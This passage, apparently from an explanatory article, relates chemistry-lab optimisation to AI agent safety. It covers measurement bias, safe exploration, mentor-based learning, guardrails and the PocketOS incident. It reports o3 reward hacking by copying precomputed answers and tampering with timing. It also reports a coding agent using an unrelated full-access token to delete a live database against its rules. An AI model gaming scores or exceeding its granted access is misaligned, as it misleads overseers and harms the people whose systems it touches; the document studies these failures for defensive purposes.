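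But ARROWS3 had only a list of phases and weights, which was an interpretation of the powder, and it acted on that list long before anyone questioned it. The campaign lasted 17 days and the correction took about two years, so a durable sample protects the scientific record better than it protects a search in progress.

How easily a laboratory can misread a result depends on the chemistry. Susan Latturner of Florida State University told Chemistry World that changing the composition of a molecular compound alters its crystal structure in obvious ways, whereas an inorganic solid can have some of its atoms replaced and keep almost the same pattern. The drug-like molecules in the earlier searches are therefore easier to identify, but mistakes still happen. *Author Correction* (Granda, Donina and colleagues, 2019) amended a *Nature* paper about an organic synthesis robot because a compound had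 been misidentified.

Checking a few results early would probably have exposed the A-Lab's most common problem. If 24 of 36 products lacked evidence of ordering, a specialist who examined three at random would have had about a 97% chance of picking at least one of them. The four inconclusive results among 40 would have been harder to find, because five random checks would have included at least one of them only about 43% of the time.

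A low score can also have causes other than a bad choice of experiment. If a robot spills half of a powder, the recipe may be fine, but an optimiser that receives only the final yield will avoid that recipe. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, recommend recording separately what the computer instructed, what happened and what the instrument measured.

### Why more trials don't help

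A Gaussian process handles random error well. If a detector reads a few points too high on one run and too low on the next, the errors average out over repeated trials. Repeated trials don't remove bias, because a biased detector is wrong in the same direction every time.

Suppose a reaction really gives a 50% yield, but a by-product looks like the product to the detector, so the readings average 70%. The prior is 40 ± 20, as in the first worked example, and the random error is 5 points. After n trials at the same setting, the standard deviation of the prediction is

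σ = 1 / √(1/20² + n/5²)

The true yield does not appear in this formula, and neither does the bias.

| Trials | Predicted yield (%) | Distance from the truth, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.2 ± 4.9 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 69.5 ± 2.5 | 7.9 |
| 16 | 69.9 ± 1.2 | 15.9 |

The prediction barely changes, but the error bar shrinks to a quarter of its size. After 16 trials, the model assigns almost no probability to a yield of 50%. Re-estimating the noise from the data would not help, because the readings are consistent with one another.

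An optimiser also makes bias more harmful than random sampling does. If 10 of 1,000 possible conditions produce the misleading by-product, about 1% of random trials will use them. An optimiser that tests one of them gets a high reading and tries similar conditions next, so it can end up using most of its trials there. The conditions it recommends are more likely to be misread than a typical set, because it selects for high readings, including false ones.

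With the temperature probe described earlier, which always reads too low, each repeated measurement would narrow the error bars around the wrong temperature, and settings that overheat could enter the safe set. LoSBO is less vulnerable because its limit on measurement error, E, covers constant errors as well as random ones and does not shrink with repetition. But whoever sets E has to know how large the bias could be.

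The remedy is to measure the most promising results again with a second method that does not have the same fault. Repeating the 14 pairs by hand in the GPT-5.4 project was one such check. These checks take little extra work in chemistry because only the few best results need them.

### Scores that an AI system can change

People who use AI agents rarely measure directly whether an agent did what they wanted. They use a proxy, such as whether a program passes its tests, how users rate an answer, or what score another model gives it. Developers also train models on these scores, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a model passes a test by storing the expected answers instead of solving the problem, training reinforces that too.

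The A-Lab had a mild version of this problem. Its team had trained the refinement program to minimise the difference between the calculated and measured patterns, but a wrong crystal structure can also give a small difference. Leeman and colleagues stress that no fit statistic alone can show that a structure is even approximately right. Still, the program could adjust only its model of the powder and had no way to alter the measured pattern.

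An AI agent may be able to alter the measurement itself. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, documented this in June 2025 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. It gave OpenAI's model o3 automatically scored tasks and searched the runs for attempts to get a high score without doing the work. It found them in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, and in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on HCAST, a larger set made up mostly of software tasks.

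One RE-Bench task was to make a program run faster. In one run, o3 found the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated, returned it as its own, and interfered with the timing so that the program seemed very fast. When METR asked o3 ten times whether behaviour like this was what the user wanted, it answered no each time, so it had evidently not misunderstood the request.

METR thinks the two sets probably differ so much because o3 could read the scoring code in RE-Bench. The sets also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not prove this. The counts include only the attempts that METR found, and they describe a model from early 2025, so today's rates may be quite different. But the experiment shows that a capable model can interfere with its own score when it has access to the scoring software.

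King (2026) writes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that "nature is honest". An experiment may be noisy or hard to interpret, but the physical world is not trying to deceive the scientist. A by-product that resembles the product does so whether or not anyone is measuring it, and a chemist who discovers the resemblance can correct for it from then on. Training an AI model is different, because the model may find another weakness in the score after it has been corrected.

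Keeping the scoring software and its records out of the agent's reach prevents the most direct interference, but an agent can still write a wrong answer that sounds convincing to a human rater. An honest agent may also be misled, for instance by a tool that returns false information.

### Harm that arrives late or goes unrecorded

In the A-Lab, a trial's result was ready once the sample had cooled and been scanned. The effects of an AI agent's actions can take much longer to appear. Suppose an agent makes 20 changes a day to a company's software, and some of them introduce a fault that shows up after 30 days. By then the agent has made 600 changes, all recorded as safe. A surrogate model trained on those data would make confident predictions for the same reason as in the yield example.

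The operator could instead mark each change as undecided until 30 days have passed. That would keep false evidence of safety out of the model, but the agent would learn nothing about this kind of fault for the first month, and somebody would have to know that 30 days is long enough.

Some harm never enters the data because nobody asks the people it affects. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 complaints and deals with 100 of them badly. Half of the satisfied customers leave a rating, but only one in ten of the others does, because most of them have given up. The company receives 450 good ratings and 10 bad ones, so the failure rate appears to be about 2% when it is 10%. More customers would make the estimate more precise but no closer to 10%.

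Chemists can check for this kind of gap because matter does not disappear. If 10 grams of material go into a sealed vessel and the identified compounds add up to 8 grams, the chemist knows the analysis is missing 2 grams. The check needs a closed vessel, and the A-Lab used open crucibles, where a phosphate ingredient evaporated and spoiled every attempt at one target. An agent that answers complaints has no total that the benefits and harms must add up to, so nothing in the data indicates that some of the harm is missing.

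### Results that a computer can check exactly

Some AI outputs are easier to check than a powder. If a system claims to have split a large number into two factors, a computer can multiply them and compare the result. If a system writes a proof in a formal language that a proof checker can process, the checker can test every step against fixed rules of logic. Neither a persuasive style nor the way the system found the proof affects the result. In these cases an AI system can try millions of wrong answers at little risk, because the checks reject them before anybody relies on them.

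The check covers only the written statement. Suppose a programmer specifies only that a sorting program's output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a proof checker will accept a proof that it does. The programmer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. These two conditions are enough for sorting, and a person can read them in a few seconds. Nobody has a comparable specification for a good reply to a complaint, or for a change to a company's accounts that harms no one.

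## Agents whose mistakes cannot be reset

A chemist can start each trial with a clean vial, but an AI agent usually starts each action in the state its last action produced. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation can't represent this because it assumes that every candidate setting is available for every trial.

### A limit on the average

Researchers often describe an agent's situation as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, the actions possible in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each action. The next state depends only on the current state and the action. A rule for choosing actions is a policy, and the usual aim is to find the policy π with the highest expected total reward:

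J(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, r is the reward, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

A constrained Markov decision process also gives each action a cost c and limits the expected total:

J_C(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ limit

Suppose an agent maintains a company's accounts, and the operator limits the expected cost of its mistakes to €10 per run. A steady policy causes €8 of extra work in every run. A risky policy usually causes none, but in one run out of 1,000 it destroys records worth €8,000. Both cost €8 on average, so both meet the limit, and the agent will use whichever earns more reward. *SteinGate* (2026) gives this as the reason a limit on expected cost is not enough in safety-critical uses. Discounting can weaken the limit further, because with a discount factor of 0.99, a loss of €8,000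 at step 500 counts as only about €53.

One remedy is to limit the average cost of the worst runs, a measure called conditional value at risk. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) describes it as an alternative to expected cost. In the worst 1% of runs, the steady policy still costs €8 on average, but the risky one costs €800. *SteinGate* instead applies a function to each run's total cost before averaging, so that the limit can target the most expensive runs. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) examines when an agent can control these rare, expensive runs at all.

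As with the quadrotor's clean flights, tests can easily miss rare disasters. Even 1,000 runs of the risky policy would have a 37% chance of producing no disaster.

Researchers who study safe exploration mostly work in simulators, where they can run far more tests than a chemistry lab can. An early example is Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019. Its simulated robots receive rewards for tasks such as reaching a goal, and separate penalties for running into hazards. The simulator resets after each run, so a robot can learn from thousands of collisions. An agent working on a company's only copy of its accounts can't learn this way, because the accounts can't be reset after a mistake.

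### A way back from every state

SafeOpt, the algorithm that tuned the quadrotor, can jump from any safe setting to any other. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) adapts it for an agent that has to travel between states. The adapted algorithm, SafeMDP, lets the agent enter a state only if the state is safe with high probability, the agent can get there safely, and it can get back. *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2021) calls this last condition returnability.

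The algorithm finds the returnable states by working backwards from the states already known to be safe. It adds any other safe state from which one action leads into this group, and repeats this until it finds no more. As in SafeOpt, a Gaussian process predicts which states are safe. The agent then takes the shortest safe route to the most uncertain state that might enlarge the safe set, takes a measurement there and updates the model.

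Turchetta and colleagues tested the method on a height map of a 120-by-70-metre area of Mars. A simulated rover could move one metre at a time in four directions. The real rover it was based on can climb slopes of up to 30°, but they limited the simulated one to 25°, or a rise of about 47 centimetres per move. The limit did not apply downhill, so the rover could enter a crater through permitted moves and then have no permitted way out.

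They ran each strategy for 525 rounds or until its first unsafe move.

| Strategy | Result |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area with no unsafe move |
| SafeMDP without the return condition | Soon got stuck, with no safe route to its next target |
| SafeMDP without the slope limit | Entered the crater and later attempted an unsafe move |
| SafeMDP without the preference for states that enlarge the safe set | Stayed safe but explored only a small area |
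| Random moves | Attempted an unsafe move after some exploration |

The comparison clearly shows that the rover needed both the slope limit and the return condition, but it is weaker evidence that SafeMDP would keep a real rover safe. Turchetta and colleagues tested only one area, and they had to tune the model's parameters to get both safety and good exploration. A rover on unknown ground could not tune them by trial and error. Like most users of SafeOpt, they also set the multiplier to a constant, so the guarantee from their proof doesn't cover the test.

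The method also assumes that the agent knows where every action leads and is uncertain only about whether the destination is safe. This is reasonable for a rover that moves one metre north, but an agent often doesn't know where an unfamiliar command will lead. GoOSE, which Turchetta and colleagues published in 2019, keeps the return condition and needs fewer measurements, but its version for Markov decision processes makes the same assumption.

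Even when an agent knows where its actions lead, someone has to decide what counts as returning to an earlier state. Suppose an agent sends an email and then goes back to the inbox. If the state records only which screen is open, the agent has returned, whatever the email said. If the state also records which emails people have received, no action leads back, so the agent may never send any. Labelling some software actions as reversible is one way to choose a definition between these extremes.

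### An agent that tries everything

A return condition is useful only if the agent can predict something about where it is going. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem in which an agent faces two unmarked doors. One leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, with no way back from either. No learning method can guarantee a good result, because the only way to learn about a door is to go through it.

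Learning theory usually assumes that an agent can recover from every mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) dropped this assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They studied agents that are asymptotically optimal, meaning that in any environment a computer could simulate, their performance eventually approaches the best possible from their current position. This standard is weak in one respect, because an agent that has permanently damaged its prospects can still meet it by doing as well as possible from there.

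They proved that such an agent will nevertheless be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1, provided that the real environment never offers it near-maximal rewards forever. The proof works by imagining a different environment:

1. Suppose the agent tries some plan ten times and then never again, although it keeps getting the chance.
2. There is a possible environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the eleventh attempt, and then gives maximal rewards forever.
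3. The agent has seen nothing that distinguishes the two, so it would also stop after ten attempts in the imaginary environment and miss those rewards. It would therefore not be optimal in every environment.
4. An agent that is optimal in every environment must therefore keep trying every plan for as long as it has the chance, including plans that could destroy it.

If each attempt at a destructive plan has a 1% chance of success, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. It can avoid eventual destruction only if the plan becomes impossible. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because an advanced agent with no means of destroying itself would also have lost many of its other abilities.

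The theorem does not specify when the disaster will happen, and a real AI agent need not be optimal in every environment that a computer could simulate. But ordinary methods also push an agent to keep exploring. In the guarantee that Srinivas and colleagues proved for the upper confidence bound, κ grows with the number of trials, so the score of a neglected candidate keeps rising until the computer tries it again. This is a sensible way to avoid missing a good catalyst, but it is a bad rule when a command could erase a disk. SafeOpt is less thorough because it searches only for the best setting it can reach safely.

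An agent can also decide that further exploration isn't worthwhile. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent initially thinks there is a 50% chance that this step never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start is worth about 0.59 per step on average, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, its estimate of the probability that the action will never give a reward rises to 99%. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying and may miss a large reward that begins at step 200.

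### Letting somebody else explore

Cohen and colleagues also propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a person who knows the task. The more the agent expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. They prove that the probability of handing over control falls to zero in the long run, while the agent's performance becomes at least as good as the mentor's.

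They tested a simplified version on a grid of 100 squares. Each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap that deducted 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee handed over control in about 7% of steps, and on average it scored higher than its mentor and three agents that explored for themselves. This was an easy test for a mentored agent, since the mentor knew every trap. Mentee can still fall into a trap when it acts on its own, because the proof covers only the safety of its exploration.

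In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) worked out when an agent can ask a mentor for help less and less often without a growing risk of catastrophe. In each round, the agent sees a case and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's chance of survival is the product of these probabilities across all rounds. The agent never learns the probabilities, only what the mentor did.

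The key assumption, local generalisation, is that the mentor's action in one case is nearly as safe in a similar case:

extra risk ≤ L × distance between the cases

L plays a similar role to the slope limit in LoSBO, but here the agent doesn't need to know its value. Suppose an agent decides whether a patient with a spot on an X-ray can go home or needs a biopsy, and only the spot's size matters. Let L be one percentage point of risk per millimetre. The agent acts alone if its choice matches what the mentor did for a spot whose size differed by at most 0.2 millimetres. Otherwise, it asks the mentor.

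If the mentor sent home a patient with a 3-millimetre spot, the agent can send home one with a 3.1-millimetre spot, at an extra risk of at most 0.1 percentage points. It has to ask the mentor about a 4.5-millimetre spot. No wrong decision can add more than 0.2 points of risk, so ten wrong decisions add at most 2 points.

The agent must also make few wrong decisions, or the small risks will add up. Plaut and colleagues' positive result therefore requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known family that is simple enough to learn, such as rules of the form "order a biopsy above a certain size". For a cut-off rule like this, their main proof also requires some randomness in the cases, so that they don't always fall where the agent is weakest. Under these conditions, as the number of rounds grows, the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question approaches zero. The gap between the mentor's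 and the agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe also approaches zero.

Without the simple family, this is impossible in the worst case. For example, there could be 1,000 narrow ranges of size, each with its own correct action that reveals nothing about the others. An agent that asks 100 questions in a million rounds has to guess in at least 900 of the ranges, and it will be wrong in about 450,000 rounds. Even if each error carries a 0.025% risk of catastrophe on average, the agent is almost certain to cause one, while the mentor, who knows the correct action in every range, would cause none.

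### Getting work done without a reset

An agent could avoid catastrophe and still be useless. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues therefore also requires the agent to obtain reward, in a Markov decision process where it can't return from some states and nobody resets it. The paper compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have obtained from the same starting point. If the agent makes a bad choice it can't undo, all the reward it misses as a result counts against it. Under the standard that Cohen and colleagues studied, that agent would still be optimal, because it does as well as it can after the bad choice.

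Much the same strategy works here. The agent follows an ordinary learning algorithm in familiar situations and asks for help in unfamiliar ones. At worst, a mistake loses the agent the reward from the whole job, so if the total risk of a mistake falls towards zero, the expected loss per step does too. Plaut and colleagues believe their proof may be the first to show that an agent can perform well and become self-sufficient in an unknown, unlimited environment where mistakes can be permanent.

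The number of questions the agent must ask is a serious practical problem. Halving the distance at which it trusts old advice roughly doubles the number of cases it needs to cover the same range if one number describes each situation, and multiplies it by about 1,000 if ten numbers do. When a job becomes ten times longer, the main term in the paper's limit on questions grows 5.6 times for one number, 9 times for ten and 9.9 times for 100. An agent that needs 100 numbers to describe its work would be guaranteed almost no reduction in how often it asks. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with a set of existing examples could help considerably.

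The agent also has to recognise unfamiliar situations without error. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 millimetres, the agent would have to treat a 3.1-millimetre spot as very different from a 2.9-millimetre one. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that detecting unfamiliar cases perfectly is a major open problem, and that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. Their model also leaves out what people learn from minor accidents. The agent learns only from its mentor, whereas a person who recovers from food poisoning is more careful afterwards.

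### Refusing when a plausible theory predicts harm

A mentor may not be available for every decision. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail that checks each proposed action against many theories of how the world works. One of the theories is assumed to be right, but which one is unknown. A majority vote can fail if the right theory is in the minority, so the guardrail uses the highest risk of harm predicted by any theory that is still credible.

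Suppose an agent proposes to delete an old folder, and the operator accepts at most a 5% chance of harm. The guardrail assigns probabilities to four theories based on the evidence so far.

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance that deletion does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the folder | 70% | 0.1% |
| People use it, but a good copy exists | 20% | 1% |
| The payroll program reads it every month | 9% | 30% |
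| It contains evidence for a lawsuit | 1% | 90% |

Weighted by probability, the average chance of harm is 3.9%, so a guardrail that used the average would allow the deletion. The guardrail of Bengio and colleagues ranks the theories by probability and keeps a theory if

its probability ≥ α × (its probability + the probabilities of all theories ranked above it)

With α = 5%, the payroll theory stays and the lawsuit theory drops out. The highest remaining prediction is 30%, so the guardrail blocks the deletion.

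The guarantee requires α to be smaller than δ, the accepted chance of failure, multiplied by the true theory's probability before any evidence came in. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory always stays on the list, and the real chance of harm never exceeds the highest prediction from any theory on the list. If the true theory started at 1% and δ is 10%, α has to be below 0.1%. An α that small also keeps the lawsuit theory on the list, which raises the estimated chance of harm to 90%.

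SafeOpt's lower confidence bound follows the same principle, because it also judges a setting by the worst result that is plausible under its model. The two methods differ in which results can count as plausible. A Gaussian process with a smooth kernel failed to predict that the solvent would decompose at 83 °C, but a list of theories can include one with that threshold, and that theory can block a trial at 85 °C even if it has little support. SafeOpt also chooses trials that could show more settings to be safe, whereas the guardrail only accepts or rejects what the agent proposes.

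Keeping minority theories could also help against tampering. Suppose one theory defines harm as damage that happens, and another as damage that appears in the log. While the log works correctly, both theories fit the data equally well, so the data can't rule out either. If the theory about real damage also counts disabling the log as harm, a guardrail that keeps both theories can refuse that action before it has ever happened.

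### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. Ten yes-or-no features described each lever, and a hidden pattern determined which features raised the reward. There were 1,024 possible patterns, or theories, all equally likely at the start. If a reward exceeded a threshold, the machine exploded and the game ended. The most profitable levers were therefore also the most dangerous. A game lasted up to 25 turns but ended early if the guardrail rejected every lever.

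They ran 10,000 games with each version. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected a lever and explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, it rejected almost every lever, so explosions were rare but reward was low. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average prediction, sometimes with less reward and more explosions.

These results don't favour the cautious rule over the simpler one. With 1,024 equally likely theories, a 90% guarantee would require α below about 0.01%, and very small values stopped the agent from doing much. Larger values were dangerous because the estimated chance of an explosion was usually too low for levers that had a 50% chance of exploding, even though it was too high for many of the safer levers.

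Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when it accepted any lever with up to a 10% chance of exploding. The risk adds up over turns, as it does over repeated trials in a reactor, so 25 turns with a 10% risk each give a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

### Wrong mentors and missing theories

A guarantee based on a mentor's performance ensures safety only if the mentor is safe. If a person has a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe in each round, the chance of at least one over 10,000 rounds is about 63%, and an agent with the same risk would still satisfy the theorem. Plaut and colleagues accept this, and suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use the agent for that task.

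Some proposals let a human mentor veto an agent's dangerous actions, which interrupts the agent less than handing control to the mentor. Cohen and colleagues point out that a mentor may never take certain dangerous actions because they are complicated and unfamiliar, yet fail to recognise the danger when an agent proposes them. Asking the mentor "What would you do?" can therefore be safer than asking "May I do this?", although the agent then cannot use good ideas that the mentor would not have had.

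The guardrail has a similar weakness, because its guarantee requires the true theory to be on the list from the start. If the old folder controls a door lock, and none of the theories includes door locks, the guardrail may calculate a low risk and allow the deletion. More data don't necessarily help, because with independent observations the probability moves towards the theories that best predict the data, and these can still be wrong about a kind of harm that has never occurred.

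Adding a general theory such as "something unknown will go wrong" would cover the door lock but could block every action. A theory that predicts harm only from actions the agent hasn't yet taken fits all the existing data, so it never loses credibility. Bengio and colleagues list this excessive caution as an open problem. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour, which would give the guardrail evidence against the theory without the agent taking the risk. But the agent would then need a demonstration for each new kind of action, and the number of questions could again become a problem.

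Nobody can calculate the exact probabilities of all theories about a real company's computers, so Bengio and colleagues expect to estimate them with neural networks. An agent that proposes thousands of actions could learn to favour those the network wrongly rates as safe, just as an optimiser keeps returning to falsely high yields.

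## AI agents that explore software and live accounts

On 24 April 2026 an AI agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. The case is unusually well documented because both PocketOS and its hosting company, Railway, published accounts of it.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* a day after the deletion. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them. A login credential didn't match, and the agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume.

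The agent needed an access token for the deletion, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to the whole account. The agent sent one request to Railway's API, the interface that programs use to send commands to the company. The API immediately deleted the volume, which held the live database.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and hadn't checked whether other environments used the volume. A language model's later explanation may not describe what led to the action, but neither company mentions any check beforehand. The agent also listed written rules it had broken. One prohibited irreversible commands in Git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Read literally, that rule didn't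 cover a hosting account, just as the waiting rule in Glasgow covered the addition of peroxide but not the heating that followed.

Railway's web dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo such a deletion. Abdelwahab writes in Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the API didn't. Another customer had lost a volume eleven days before PocketOS did. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee explained that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48 hours applied only to the dashboard.

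The ordinary backups were deleted along with the volume, and the latest copy that PocketOS could restore on its own was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data from separate backups that it keeps for disasters such as the loss of a data centre.

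### Paying for a check before acting

The agent could have looked up which environments used the volume before deleting it. Expected improvement and the upper confidence bound are rules for choosing between trials, but an agent also has to decide whether a check is worth making first. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) study this decision in *Calibrate-Then-Act* by giving an agent explicit probabilities and letting it reason from them.

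In their simplest setting, Pandora's Box, a prize worth 1 is in one of three boxes. The agent can commit to a box straight away or open boxes to check them first, but each check multiplies the final reward by a discount γ. Suppose the boxes have a 60%, 30% and 10% chance of holding the prize. Guessing the most likely box is then worth 0.60 on average. Checking first is worth 0.86 if γ is 0.9, so the agent should check, but only 0.45 if γ is 0.5, so it should guess.

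According to Ding and colleagues, the best rule is to guess when the most likely box has a probability above γ, and otherwise to check that box. This rule is optimal for two boxes, but with three it leads to slightly too much checking. With the probabilities above and γ = 0.65, following the rule means checking, which is worth 0.585, when guessing is worth 0.60.

A small model, Qwen3-8B, followed the rule in 23% of 100 games without the probabilities and in 94% with them. Nobody can follow the rule reliably without the probabilities, so the result mainly shows that the model can use them when it has them. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, it followed the rule in only 20% of games, even with the probabilities.

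In the other two settings, somebody has to estimate the probabilities:

- In question answering, the agent either answers from memory or looks the answer up, which reduces the reward. The model first states how confident it is, and a correction fitted to other questions adjusts the number. This cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 62 percentage points to 3.
- In file reading, the agent writes code to load a data file without knowing its format. It can test one detail of the format at a time or simply run the code. A separate small model predicts the format from the file's name, with about 67% accuracy.

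The estimates raised the average reward from 0.283 to 0.293 in question answering. In file reading, where both versions of the agent had been trained on the task, it rose from 0.259 to 0.268. These gains are small, but the agents also behaved more sensibly. The trained agent without the estimates always tested before running any code, however much testing reduced the reward, while the one with them ran the code first more often when doing so reduced the reward only slightly.

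Bayesian optimisation divides the work in the same way: a surrogate model makes the predictions and an acquisition function chooses what to try next. Neither method distinguishes a harmful failure from a harmless one. The worst outcome in all three settings is a reward of zero, so the agent has no reason to treat a wrong guess that destroys a database differently from a wrong answer to a quiz question.

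### Looking around first

Chemists usually begin a search with trials spread across the whole range. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents benefit from similar early exploration. The researchers gave agents up to 100 steps to explore simulated households, science experiments and a crafting game with no task, then counted how many of the important places, objects and possible actions each agent had discovered.

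Each explorer's notes went to the same small agent, Qwen3-4B, which then attempted the real tasks. The last column shows how much the notes changed its success rate.

| Explorer | Share discovered (%) | Change in success (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5 | +8.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3 | +2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5 | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on tasks only | 18.8 | −0.8 |

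Notes from explorers that had discovered less than a third of what there was to find were worse than no notes, and training a model only to complete tasks made it explore less. Ye and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3-4B on one exploration run for every five task runs. Without a separate exploration phase, its success rate was 77.2%, compared with 73.9% after training on tasks alone. Exploring first raised it to 79.5%, so more of the improvement came from the mixed training than from the exploration phase.

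Free exploration was harmless here because the simulated kitchens can be reset. The exploration score has no penalty for damage, so training on it does not teach an agent to avoid the delete button. On a live account, the agent should only read during the exploration phase, or explore a copy of the account instead.

Many models don't gather information before acting unless someone trains them to. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, found that all 19 open-weight models tested typically acted at the first opportunity. An agent asked to increase a patient's medication, for example, should first look up the right dose in the medical records. Some agents gathered information and then offered the user clear options, which usually scored well for both safety and helpfulness. But training didn't lead models to this strategy, and across the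 training methods, the safer models were consistently less helpful.

### Rehearsing on a copy or in a simulation

A sandbox is an isolated copy of a system in which an agent can run real commands. The operator can delete it afterwards and start again from the same point, as a chemist does with clean glassware. A sandbox test is more like a reaction in a small flask than a calculation, because it runs real software. As with the small flask, the results may not hold at full scale. A command that works on 1,000 records may behave differently on ten million, or while other people are changing the records.

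PocketOS's staging environment was supposed to provide this kind of separation, but the agent working there could reach a token for the live system. A sandbox confines an agent only if the sandbox contains no credentials for systems outside it.

Emulated tools involve no real software. In ToolEmu, the benchmark of 144 tasks that Plaut used, the agent issues a command, a second language model writes a plausible output for the tool, and a third scores the result. An agent can therefore practise dispatching firefighters without anyone building a dispatch system.

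The nearest equivalent in chemistry is a process model, which predicts what a plant will do from equations for heat and flow. A process model has to obey the conservation of energy, and engineers can correct it with measurements from the plant, whereas an emulator relies only on what a language model has learned about software. If the language model also assumed that deleting a staging volume affects only staging, the rehearsal would not reveal the mistake. Plaut found that scores changed little between capable emulators, which is evidence of consistency but doesn't show that any of the emulators matched real tools.

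### Three ways to test a command

Suppose an agent thinks that a clean-up command will cure a fault in a company's software. It can read the log, run the command on a copy or run it on the live system. In the table, the information value is what the company expects to gain from what the agent finds out. For the live run it includes the benefit of curing the fault at once. An irreversible loss of data would cost €10,000, so

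expected value = information value − cost − chance of loss × €10,000

| Action | Information value (€) | Cost (€) | Chance of irreversible loss | Expected value (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the log | 10 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Run on a copy | 60 | 20 | 0.01% | 39 |
| Run on the live system | 150 | 5 | 0.5% | 95 |

Running on the live system has the higher expected value unless the data are worth more than about €21,400. A hard constraint that allows at most a 0.1% chance of loss rules out the live run whatever the data are worth, so the agent uses the copy. Over 200 decisions like this one, live runs would have a 63% chance of causing at least one irreversible loss, compared with 2% for copies.

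The table understates the value of reading the log because it includes only what the agent would learn about the fault. The agent may also learn which data the command would touch. Suppose the command can't reach customer data in 39 cases out of 40, and has a 20% chance of destroying them in the remaining case, for an average risk of 0.5%. An agent that reads the log first can run the command live in the 39 safe cases and use the copy in the other. This plan is worth about €141, which is more than running the command live without reading the log, and it also meets the constraint.

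Both rules depend on the chance of loss, which in practice the agent would often estimate itself. If it estimated 0.05% instead of 0.5%, the live run would pass the constraint too. The limit is safer if it doesn't depend on the agent's own estimate.

### Classing actions by whether they can be undone

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes a limit based on recovery. It sorts actions into five classes and suggests a policy for each.

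| Class | What can be recovered | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | There is nothing to recover | Act |
| R1 | The agent can restore a saved earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
| R2 | A known further step, at a limited cost, leads to an acceptable state | Ask, or use an approved budget |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
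| R4 | Nothing can recall or make up for the effect | Never act alone |

A program assigns the class from written rules about the tool and its settings, without using a language model, and treats any action it doesn't recognise as R4. The class depends on how an action is carried out as well as what it does. Based on Railway's description, a volume deleted through the dashboard could be recovered for 48 hours, but deleting one through the API belonged in R4.

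Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools and found that the program followed its rules in all 738 checks. But the checks came from the same rules, so they don't show that the ratings are right. Sufi then rated 148 of the tools again, mostly by approving suggestions from an AI system. Only 75 ratings matched the originals, and 67 of the others were stricter. Since one of the designers disagreed with about half of the original ratings in this sample, other users will probably disagree with the list too.

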